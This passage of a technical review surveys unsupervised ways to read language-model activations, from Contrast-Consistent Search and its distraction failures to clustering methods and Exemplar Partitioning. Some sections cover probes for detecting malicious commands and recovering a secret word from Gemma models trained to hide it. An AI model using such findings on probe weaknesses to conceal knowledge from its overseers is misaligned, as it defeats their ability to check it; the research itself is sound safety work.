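Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy these losses. The case for CCS was that few features other than truth would.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It might return 1 when the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q), and substitute:

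consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is

½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

so a probe with a perfect score reports whether the number of letters is even.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem applies to any probe, perfect or not. The probe's answers to any chosen questions can be reversed by replacing both outputs p with 1 − p. This doesn't change the consistency loss, (p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)², because it only reverses the sign inside the bracket. It can change the confidence loss as Burns and colleagues wrote it, which rewards outputs near 0 but ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for that asymmetry, so they take the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) instead, which stays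 the same after the replacement. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a probe with the same loss as the original.

These proofs allow the probe to return any number for any text. But a real CCS probe is linear, and a model is unlikely to have a direction for whether a text has an even number of letters. The theorems show that the losses can't single out truth, but not that CCS will find nonsense. Its success therefore depends on which features have directions in the model and how prominent those directions are.

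### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B) and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, far more than most models studied in this field. On each task, they compared CCS with k-means (two clusters) and PCA, both applied to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), and with logistic regression trained on labels. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

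The first experiment's task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. All three unsupervised methods (k-means, PCA and CCS) classified Chinchilla's activations well by sentiment without the extra word, but their accuracy dropped to 50%, the level expected from guessing, when it was added. K-means and PCA had separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts. CCS's results varied with its starting values, and a substantial number of its 50 runs separated the two words perfectly.

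It is odd that this can happen at all, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, and subtracting one from the other should remove it. The explanation that Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer is that models also have directions for combinations of features. Let a be +1 if the text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative". Let b be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, and let t be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a simplified version of their account, the activation is

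a·u + b·v + t·r + ab·w + at·s

where u, v, r, w and s are perpendicular vectors. The product at is +1 exactly when the answer is right, so s is the truth direction. Normalisation removes a·u. Subtracting the second text from the first then cancels b·v and t·r, because b and t are the same in both, and leaves

2b·w + 2t·s

The word still has an effect through its combination with the answer. PCA and two-cluster k-means will find whichever of w and s is longer, the same competition between features that causes problems for clustering in general. Normalisation can't separate w from s either, because truth in this task is also a combination of the review and the answer.

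The effect varied with the model and the task. When the task was to name the topic of a text, k-means and PCA mostly found the right answer in Chinchilla despite the extra word, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The extra word had less effect in T5-FLAN-XXL than in the other two models.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. In Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when the prompt stated her opinion five times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the direction may have nothing to do with Alice's beliefs, because the probe could be detecting only whether the word "positive"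 or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but she never stated an opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give for company texts, while nearly all stayed accurate on other topics. K-means and PCA mostly gave the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout.

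The fourth experiment tested three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a distraction. One prompt was plain, one included instructions to take each question literally, and one attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. There is no principled way to choose the prompt without labels to check the result against.

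The labelled probe did well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained the information. Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the questions it was trained on, which overstates how well it works. But when Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review experiments on Mistral-7B with held-out reviews, the labelled probe still reached 94% accuracy with random words and 85% with Alice's stated opinion.

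### How much the contrast pairs do by themselves

Burns and colleagues found that PCA on the differences between paired activations, which uses no consistency loss, reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons drew attention to this result in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his estimate that PCA is roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. That ratio slightly overstates how close PCA comes, since guessing already gets half the questions right, but PCA still achieves about 95% of CCS's gain over guessing. Emmons concluded that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs. This makes CCS much closer to a targeted search than its lack of labels suggests.

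The similarity isn't a coincidence. If X and Y are the readings of the two texts along some direction, both with mean zero after normalisation, then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Laurito and colleagues point out that the first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, a form of confidence. The last term raises the total when the two readings have opposite signs, a form of consistency. PCA on differences therefore rewards similar properties to CCS.

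Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately and together on Llama-2-7B. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. The consistency loss is easy to minimise along a direction in which the activations barely vary, because both outputs then stay near 0.5. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, which are also the ones PCA finds.

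But their results also include the best evidence that consistency matters. When they read the activation at the full stop after a statement about which country a city is in, PCA on the differences got 51%, while CCS got 98%. The truth was in PCA's second direction, which scored 97%. On short comparisons and Amazon reviews, PCA failed at the full stop in the same way. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a simpler criterion, which amounts to finding the unit vector w that minimises

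Σᵢ (w · φ̃(xᵢ⁺))(w · φ̃(xᵢ⁻))

This sum is most negative when the two texts of each pair lie far out on opposite sides. Its minimum can be found exactly, without random seeds, and this method scored 99% on the cities. So Emmons's observation holds on average over the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, but fails badly in some other cases.

The method also returns further directions in order of strength, and these can help reveal a badly built dataset. One example is COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS typically did little better than chance on it. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest readings along the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction could be used to pick the right answer 70% of the time. Changing the answer had changed the mood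 of the text as well as its truth, and the difference in mood was more prominent.

Burns had already made a similar defence, suggesting that perhaps only a few features look like truth and that a researcher can list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is as consistent under negation as the truth is. Adding more logical requirements to the loss wouldn't exclude these beliefs. If the COPA result is typical, though, the first few directions are still worth inspecting.

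### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues' repair uses clustering to remove whatever is distracting the probe. They average the two activations of each pair. In the notation above, everything that contains a cancels, and the average is

b·v + t·r

If v is large, the averages form a Banana cluster and a Shed cluster. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that detects dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, finds them without labels. The researchers then normalise "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. In the Banana cluster b is always +1, so ab·w is just a·w, and subtracting the mean of each set of texts removes it. The truth term at·s remains, because t still varies within the cluster.

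The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, normalised within clusters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, normalised within clusters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The algebra also shows how normalisation could fail. If r were larger than v, the clusters would separate positive reviews from negative ones. Then t would be constant within each cluster, and normalisation would delete the truth direction. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the pair averages carry no information about the answer. This seemed to hold in their data, but a researcher without labels has no easy way to check it.

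The repair also did not make PCA less sensitive to the choice of prompt. On a set of true and false claims, PCA with or without clustering scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with the literal and professor prompts. The labelled probe scored 0.81 with all three prompts.

Laurito and colleagues found the strongest evidence in favour of unsupervised probes when they tried to repeat the experiment with Alice's implied opinion. When the prompt showed Alice avoiding the answer "company", the accuracy of Mistral-7B's direct answers on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. PCA was right every time on the same texts, and no CCS probe tracked Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the results differ from Chinchilla's because a model with 7 billion parameters doesn't represent an implied opinion prominently enough to affect the probe. If they are right, the problem would get worse in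 larger models.

### Searches without labels in 2025 and 2026

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) use CCS to check whether a model's representations are coherent. They pair a harmful claim with a safe one, often its negation, and make two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". If p and q are the probe's outputs for the two claims with "Yes", and p′ and q′ are its outputs with "No", their contradiction index is pq + p′q′, which is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. As a control, they replace "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores get worse in models that had separated the claims well, which suggests that those probes responded to the negation and not just to an extra word. This result doesn't show that the probes track belief, since a direction for harmful content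 would also separate the claims.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which uses the model's output probabilities instead of looking for a direction in its activations. It searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its accuracy was 77% on school mathematics problems, against 67% for CCS, and 91% on TruthfulQA, against 63%, even though CCS was scored using its best layer and the better of its two ways of assigning true and false.

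*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of both kinds on Llama 3.1, under conditions closer to those in which someone would need them. In one test, the methods had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which was right half the time, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. Normalising within clusters didn't appreciably reduce the loss caused by the professor's answer. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

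Using equal numbers of true and false answers is another form of hidden guidance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that all the original experiments had used balanced data, which nobody can guarantee without knowing the answers. If t is always +1, then at·s becomes a·s, and normalisation removes the truth signal along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Canavan and colleagues found, as this argument predicts, that CCS and PCA got much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. But both methods did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which the argument doesn't explain.

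Balance matters most when the aim is to catch something rare. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods ranked malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones, after training on data in which 99% or 100% of sequences were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the label-free methods scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 on the model with 8 billion.

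## Partitioning activations into regions: k-means trees and exemplars

Unlike contrast pairs, clustering a broad sample of activations does not require choosing a concept in advance, and researchers tried it long before transformers existed. Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, drawn from a 29-word vocabulary. The network read one word at a time and carried 150 numbers forward as its memory. Each word's input vector was perpendicular to all the others, so the vectors did not encode any similarity between "cat" and "mouse".

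Elman averaged the 150 numbers over all occurrences of each word and ran hierarchical clustering on the 29 averages. This method starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It also separated verbs that need a direct object from verbs that never take one, and put nouns for people, animals, food and breakable things in separate groups.

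Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. The 150 numbers depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same type follow the same words, so their averages would be similar anyway. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual occurrences, and none appeared in another word's branch. But even an untrained network receives a different input for each word, so this check doesn't fully address Plate's objection. Running the same clustering on an untrained network, as a null baseline, would be more convincing. Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. "Zog" appeared where "man" had been, which could only be due to the surrounding words. Elman took this as a sign that the network had learned where such words occur, though Plate's explanation predicts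 much the same result.

### Hierarchical clustering and its cost

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of points, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of points. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) put the memory required for 200,000 activations at about 400 GB. They started with 5 million tokens of news text and cut them to about 210,000 by removing grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. Their analysis of BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018, therefore leaves out the most common English words.

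They cut the tree for each layer into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its closest neighbour in the tree contained decimals used for sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", although the sentences didn't indicate anyone's sex. The annotators saw only real clusters, so the study doesn't show how often they would have judged a random group of words meaningful.

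Dalvi and colleagues also compared the clusters with existing categories, which gave lower figures. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. In the last layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, while no other type of category matched more than 10%. Using nine broad parts of speech instead of the usual finer ones raised the share that matched a part of speech to 50%. At the embedding layer, many clusters contained words that shared a string of letters. Matches with grammatical categories were most common in the middle and upper layers.

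*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reused this procedure to explain individual predictions, but the procedure's computational demands remained a problem. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) kept at most 20 occurrences of each word when running the procedure for comparison.

### Doubts about k-means

K-means takes much less compute, but it seemed to impose the wrong shapes on clusters. The boundary between two centroids is flat and halfway between them, so every cluster is a convex region. Suppose the data form two thin parallel strips, each 20 units long and 4 units apart. Separating the strips puts the centroids 2 units either side of the middle and lowers the mean squared distance to the nearest centroid by 2² = 4. Cutting both strips in half crosswise puts the centroids 5 units either side and lowers it by 5² = 25. With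 two centroids, the crosswise cut therefore fits the k-means objective better, even though it mixes the strips.

Dalvi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to add new tokens to their clusters. Assigning each token to the nearest centroid was inaccurate, which they attributed to "non-spherical and irregularly shaped clusters", and a trained classifier worked better. *Deep Clustering*, an undated research note, describes k-means as "notorious for failing to model irregular datasets". It also points out that a method's failure to find a feature doesn't show that the feature is absent.

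K-means did better in the direct comparison. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) divided the last-layer activations of a BERT model, fine-tuned to label parts of speech, into 600 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag, and a tag as covered if at least one cluster matched it. They also tried the leaders algorithm, which condenses the data in a single pass before hierarchical clustering. Each point joins an earlier point if it is within a set distance of it, and otherwise becomes a new "leader".

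| Method | Words | Clusters matching a tag | Tags covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 48% | 60% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Leaders, then hierarchical | 906,000 | 62% | 71% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68% | 76% |

On the full data, k-means needed about 14 GB of memory, while the leaders method needed over 400 GB. Irregular shapes probably matter less with 600 clusters than with two, because many small clusters can cover a region of any shape, but one category then ends up split across many clusters.

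These scores come from a model that had just been trained on the tags used for scoring. In Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on them, only 27.5% of the k-means clusters at layer 20 matched a tag, and these clusters covered 56% of the tags. When Hawasly and colleagues removed rare and very common words, as hierarchical clustering required, coverage fell to 29%. So some of the structure that hierarchical clustering missed was probably in those words.

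K-means has since been a baseline for other methods. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) ran k-means with 1,000 clusters alongside SAEs, but used labels to choose the best cluster for each concept. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared k-means with a learned codebook. They trained a small network to replace each activation with the nearest of a few hundred stored vectors and rebuild the original from that vector alone. Activations that share a stored vector form one "concept".

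To test whether a concept affected the model's output, Yu and colleagues removed its direction from the activation that determines the answer and measured the change in the model's confidence. Removing the codebook's concepts caused the largest change in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. For toxic comments in Llama-2-7B, the change was 0.123, against 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means. In RoBERTa, an older model similar to BERT, the three methods were within 0.02 of one another. The comparison may have disadvantaged k-means, because Yu and colleagues assigned new tokens to centroids by angle, while k-means forms clusters by distance. The codebook more clearly saved memory, using 2.5 GB for 500,000 activations while k-means used 17.5 GB.

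### Density peaks in exam questions

Some algorithms make no assumption that clusters are convex. In 2024, Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for places where activations are packed most densely. They estimated the density around each point as

k / (N · V)

where N is the number of points and V is the volume of the ball that just reaches the point's k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. They calculated V in the intrinsic dimension of the data, not in thousands of dimensions. Each peak in density became a cluster, unless the dip between it and a neighbouring peak was too shallow to be statistically reliable, in which case the two merged. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.

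The texts were 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, and the activations came from the last token of each prompt. Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. When the prompt contained only the question, the index stayed below 0.27. With five worked examples before the question, it reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. At its best layer, Llama-3-8B had 77 clusters, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the points came from one subject. Related subjects also had neighbouring peaks, so chemistry was near physics in the hierarchy.

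Clusters match meaning better here than in any of the other work on raw activations described so far, largely because of the choice of texts. Every text was an exam question in the same format, so subject was one of the main things that varied. The clusters may also partly reflect repeated text, because MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject, and questions on the same subject probably shared the same five. The clusters were clearest around the third or fourth layer, which is very early for an abstract category and consistent with this explanation. Doimo and colleagues instead interpret the result as the model using context to identify the subject sooner.

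The clusters by subject largely disappeared after the middle of the network. In the later layers of models trained further on such questions, a few large clusters formed around the answer letters A, B, C and D. A generic search on the same questions would have found clusters by subject in the first half of the network and clusters by answer in the second.

The method's density estimates become unreliable above roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension of these activations reached about 22. Density could well be harder to estimate for a broad sample of text.

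### A k-means tree on Qwen2.5-7B

In 2026, a researcher returned to plain k-means with a broad sample of text and no particular task. The researcher ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the first 512 tokens of each of 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. This gave nearly 25 million activations at layer 20. The researcher left out the first token of each document, which helps because massive activations often occur there.

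The researcher centred and normalised the activations, then used k-means to sort a random million of them into 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting each cluster in two, using k-means with k = 2, gave 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters. The researcher then assigned each of the 25 million activations to the nearest cluster.

Even the first 64 clusters were easy to interpret. Some contained adjectives, verbs or nouns, and others contained place names, biomedical terms or drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical half split again into objects and spaces. Other splits made little sense. When the verb cluster split, for example, forms of "to be" such as "is" and "was" ended up on both sides. At the finest level, the word "in" had several clusters of its own, including one for its use after a verb, one for the start of a sentence and one for medical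 texts.

Clusters of nouns and verbs like Elman's thus also appeared in a transformer with 7 billion parameters. To measure how coherent the clusters were, the researcher took 20 examples from one cluster and, as a decoy set, one example from each of 20 other clusters. Each example from the real set had the relevant token marked and up to 25 tokens of context on either side. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick the real set. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials, where guessing would score 50%. For the features of an SAE trained on the same layer, it was right about 79% of the time.

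This result doesn't show that k-means finds better concepts than SAEs. The test used the 20 strongest examples of each cluster or feature, and the researcher pointed out that the two methods had very different numbers of examples to choose from. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. Each of the SAE's 65,536 features had about 39 candidates, so the top 20 were about half of them. The SAE's sets therefore included many weak examples, which are often hard to interpret.

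The imbalance remains in the deepest part of the tree. With the same pool of examples, 2,048 clusters would have about 5,000 candidates each. The top 20 would then be the top 0.4%, which is still a far stricter selection than the SAE's. A fair test would draw examples for both methods from the same range of strengths, such as the top 1%, or at random from all members.

The 97% also calls for caution because the judge can pick the real set without reading the context if all 20 marked tokens are the word "in". Grouping tokens by spelling, with no language model involved, would probably also score close to 100%. The test shows that the most typical members of a cluster have something obvious in common, but it doesn't measure how much information the clusters add to a list of words.

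The researcher also checked whether the clusters affect the model's output. If h is the activation of the last token in a prompt, μ is the mean activation and c is the centroid of a cluster, the intervention replaced h with

h′ = μ + ‖h − μ‖ · c / ‖c‖

The new vector points from the mean towards the chosen centroid and is as far from the mean as the original was. In one example, the prompt was the start of a line of Java code, "import java", and the centroid came from a cluster of the token "org" in similar lines. The model continued as though the line had read "import org". In another, the centroid of a cluster of sentence-final full stops replaced the activation of "was" mid-sentence, and the model's next token began with a capital letter, as if a new sentence had started.

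These centroids are evidently close enough to real activations for the later layers to process them normally, which is not guaranteed for an average. But there were only two examples, with no success rate over many clusters and no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Both examples also changed which word the model treated as the last one, so they don't show whether a centroid can change a property such as topic while the word stays the same.

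The researcher's list of future work included repeating the clustering with different random starting points, to see whether the same clusters came back, and running the standard SAE benchmarks. It also included clustering the activations of a model with random weights, since SAEs can produce interpretable-looking features even from such a model. Clusters of single words might well appear there too, because a random network still gives different words different activations.

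### Exemplar Partitioning

The other 2026 method has results on most of these points. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the single pass of the leaders algorithm but dropped the hierarchical clustering that used to follow it, so the leaders, called exemplars, define the final regions. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Take a sample of activations to estimate a centre μ and a distance threshold.
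2. Convert each new activation a to φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖, and find the exemplar with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. If the exemplar is within the threshold, add the activation to its region. Otherwise, make the activation a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a full batch of activations, usually 16,384, has produced no new exemplar.

Each activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar. An exemplar is a real activation from a known text, so a researcher can run that text through the same model or another one, take the activation at a different layer, and see which region the new activation falls into there.

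The more usual choice would be to represent each region by the running mean of its members. When Rumbelow tried this, a few giant regions often swallowed most of the data as their means moved towards the mean of all activations. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the activations in some broad group all have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another. A single member then has a similarity of 0.1 to a newcomer, but the average of n members has

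0.1n / √(n + 0.1n(n − 1))

which is 0.30 for n = 100. Averaging cancels what is particular to each member and keeps what they share, so a region becomes more attractive to newcomers as it grows. The new members then make the average more general still. An exemplar never moves, so it can't start this cycle. K-means avoids it by reassigning all the points in every round.

The threshold is a percentile p of the distances between pairs of activations in the initial sample. With p = 1, an activation joins an exemplar only if the two are closer together than 99% of the sampled pairs. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. Once the user chooses p, the algorithm determines the number of regions, so p serves much the same purpose as k in k-means. The larger dictionary took 15 million tokens to build, while the SAEs Rumbelow used for comparison were trained on 4 billion.

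With a fixed threshold, the number of regions also varies with the type of text. At layer 20 and p = 8, conversations with a chatbot filled 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and computer code 42. Part of the difference between chat and code may come from the stopping rule, which ended the code run after about 41,000 activations and the chat run after 80,000.

### Whether the same regions come back

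The result depends on the order of the data, because the first activation to arrive in an empty part of the space becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five orders, at three thresholds. She paired regions across dictionaries so that their means were as similar as possible overall, and scored each region by its average cosine similarity to its partners.

Large, compact regions were the most stable. If n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors (1 if they all point the same way), the statistic

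D = log₁₀(n · c²)

had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with stability. A region with 1,000 members and c = 0.5 has D = 2.4, while one with five members and c = 0.9 has D = 0.6. Size did most of the work, as the logarithm of n alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65. Since D requires only one dictionary, a researcher can use it to discard doubtful regions without building a second.

The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 for the 20% of regions with the highest D. For the 20% with the lowest D it was 0.59 to 0.62, which is an angle of more than 50 degrees. Even these lower similarities are far above the near-zero similarity of unrelated vectors in 2,304 dimensions. But the matching procedure picks good partners from hundreds or thousands of candidates, and neighbouring regions within a single dictionary may be quite similar too. Without knowing how similar those neighbours are, we can't tell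 whether 0.6 means that a region reappeared in a slightly different place or only that the new dictionary had some other region nearby.

### Looking for a hidden word

The most striking results come from 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to play a guessing game. Each version gives clues to one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever writing it. Rumbelow collected layer 32 activations from 500 transcripts for each model, using only the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. These tokens are identical every time, so the regions could not simply sort activations by word.

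She then ran the original Gemma on the same transcripts and kept the regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original. To interpret a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those 17 the word came first. For "book" and "song", the highest-ranked tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these two, the method found the secret word or related words in 19 models. It found nothing for "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

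Chance can't explain this. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so if the rankings were random, the probability that any of 100 candidate regions would have a given word in its top four would be well under 1%. In the case that Rumbelow checked, "gold", the word didn't leak from the transcripts either. One of the 500 transcripts contained the word, and removing it left the result unchanged.

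Rumbelow didn't need the secret word to build the list of new regions, but did need it to pick the right region from the list, so someone who didn't know the word would have a harder time. When Rumbelow looked only at the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model, the word was among the top four tokens in 13 of 21 cases. The readable regions for "cloud", "blue" and "flag" had ten activations or fewer. In a separate trial, another model guessed the secret word with the help of the most prominent new region. The region helped with "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made guesses worse for "chair", where it stood for "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where the guesser often chose "banner".

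The ranking also depends on the layer. The word "gold" ranked first or second at layers 28, 32 and 36, but 20,624th at layer 20 and 89,424th at layer 40.

The search used no labels, but the experiment's design guided it heavily. The original model served as a control, the transcripts all came from the guessing game, and the choice of tokens held the current word constant. In effect, each transcript was a contrast pair that differed only in the model. A simple difference in means between the two models' activations might therefore reveal many of the same words, and would be the natural baseline for judging what the regions add.

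### Word, grammar and topic

In broad samples of text, clusters of raw activations mostly capture the current word and its grammatical role, along with some topics that have a distinctive vocabulary. This is true of BERT and Qwen, and it fits Osman and colleagues' finding that an activation's nearest neighbours in the early and middle layers nearly all come from text ending in the same noun. Other properties appeared when the researchers held the word constant. The exam questions all ended in a standard format, and their activations clustered by subject and answer. The guessing-game activations came from two fixed tokens, and their regions revealed a word that did not appear in the text.

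Rumbelow attributes the pattern to stronger features splitting the data first. For colour words in several languages, for example, coarse regions might contain one colour each, with "red" and "rouge" together. Finer regions would split each colour by language, and still finer ones would split each of those by grammatical role. With 11 colours, 10 languages and 8 roles, the finest level would have 880 regions, but no level would have a single region for French.

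A small experiment reproduced this in Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt had a number, a background colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and the activations came from the last token. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one separated the six colour combinations almost perfectly. No threshold gave regions for the background colour alone. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it never had its own region, but it split both the red region and the blue region.

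A region's description can miss a weak feature even when the regions separate activations by that feature. If a region contains one word in one grammatical role, a person or model asked what its members have in common will probably name the word and omit the role. Rumbelow suggests asking instead how a region differs from its neighbours, but hasn't tested this.

Rumbelow measured this loss by training classifiers to predict properties of whole texts, such as sentiment, news topic or programming language. Some classifiers used only the fraction of a text's tokens in each region, while others used the average of the activations themselves. Accuracy was 79% with 203 regions and about 87% with 20,295, compared with 96% using the activations. If guessing would be right half the time, the 203 regions preserved about 62% of the activations' gain over guessing, and the 20,295 regions about 80%. That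 is a lot for a method that reduces each activation to a single label, and it is consistent with Exemplar Partitioning's good scores for detecting concepts on AxBench. But these classifiers combine the labels of many tokens, so their accuracy is weaker evidence of how informative a region is about a single token.

The regions also differ from SAE features. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region with the 100 that scored highest for each SAE feature. At best, about one region in five had a close counterpart among the features. Only 7% of SAE features had a close counterpart among the regions in the largest dictionary.

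Labelling an activation only by its nearest region discards information, but some of it can be recovered from the distances to other regions. In the experiment with three colours, the nearest region always gave the final colour and the second-nearest gave the background colour. This works when there are three regions with obvious meanings. With thousands of regions, an activation close to both A and B is not necessarily a sum of A and B. Describing how activations vary within a region also requires giving each region its own directions, as in mixtures of factor analyzers.

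## Regions with their own subspaces: mixtures of factor analyzers and neighbour distance

A mixture of factor analyzers describes each region by a centroid and a few directions along which its members vary. Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) credits Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) with the mixture version, which approximates a curved shape with many small flat pieces. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied mixtures of factor analyzers to language model activations, apparently for the first time.

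### The model, with a two-dimensional example

The method assumes that an activation x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centroid and the columns of the matrix Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which its members mainly vary. The vector z holds one number per loading, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is independent noise in every coordinate. The members of region k then have the covariance

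Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. In Llama-3.1-8B, where an activation has 4,096 coordinates, an unrestricted covariance matrix would need over 8 million numbers per region. Ten loadings need 40,960.

If πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k, and N is the normal density, the likelihood of an activation is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

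Training starts from k-means centroids and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to make the average of log p(x) as high as possible. The probability that x came from region k, called the region's responsibility for x, is then

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

and each activation goes to the region with the highest responsibility.

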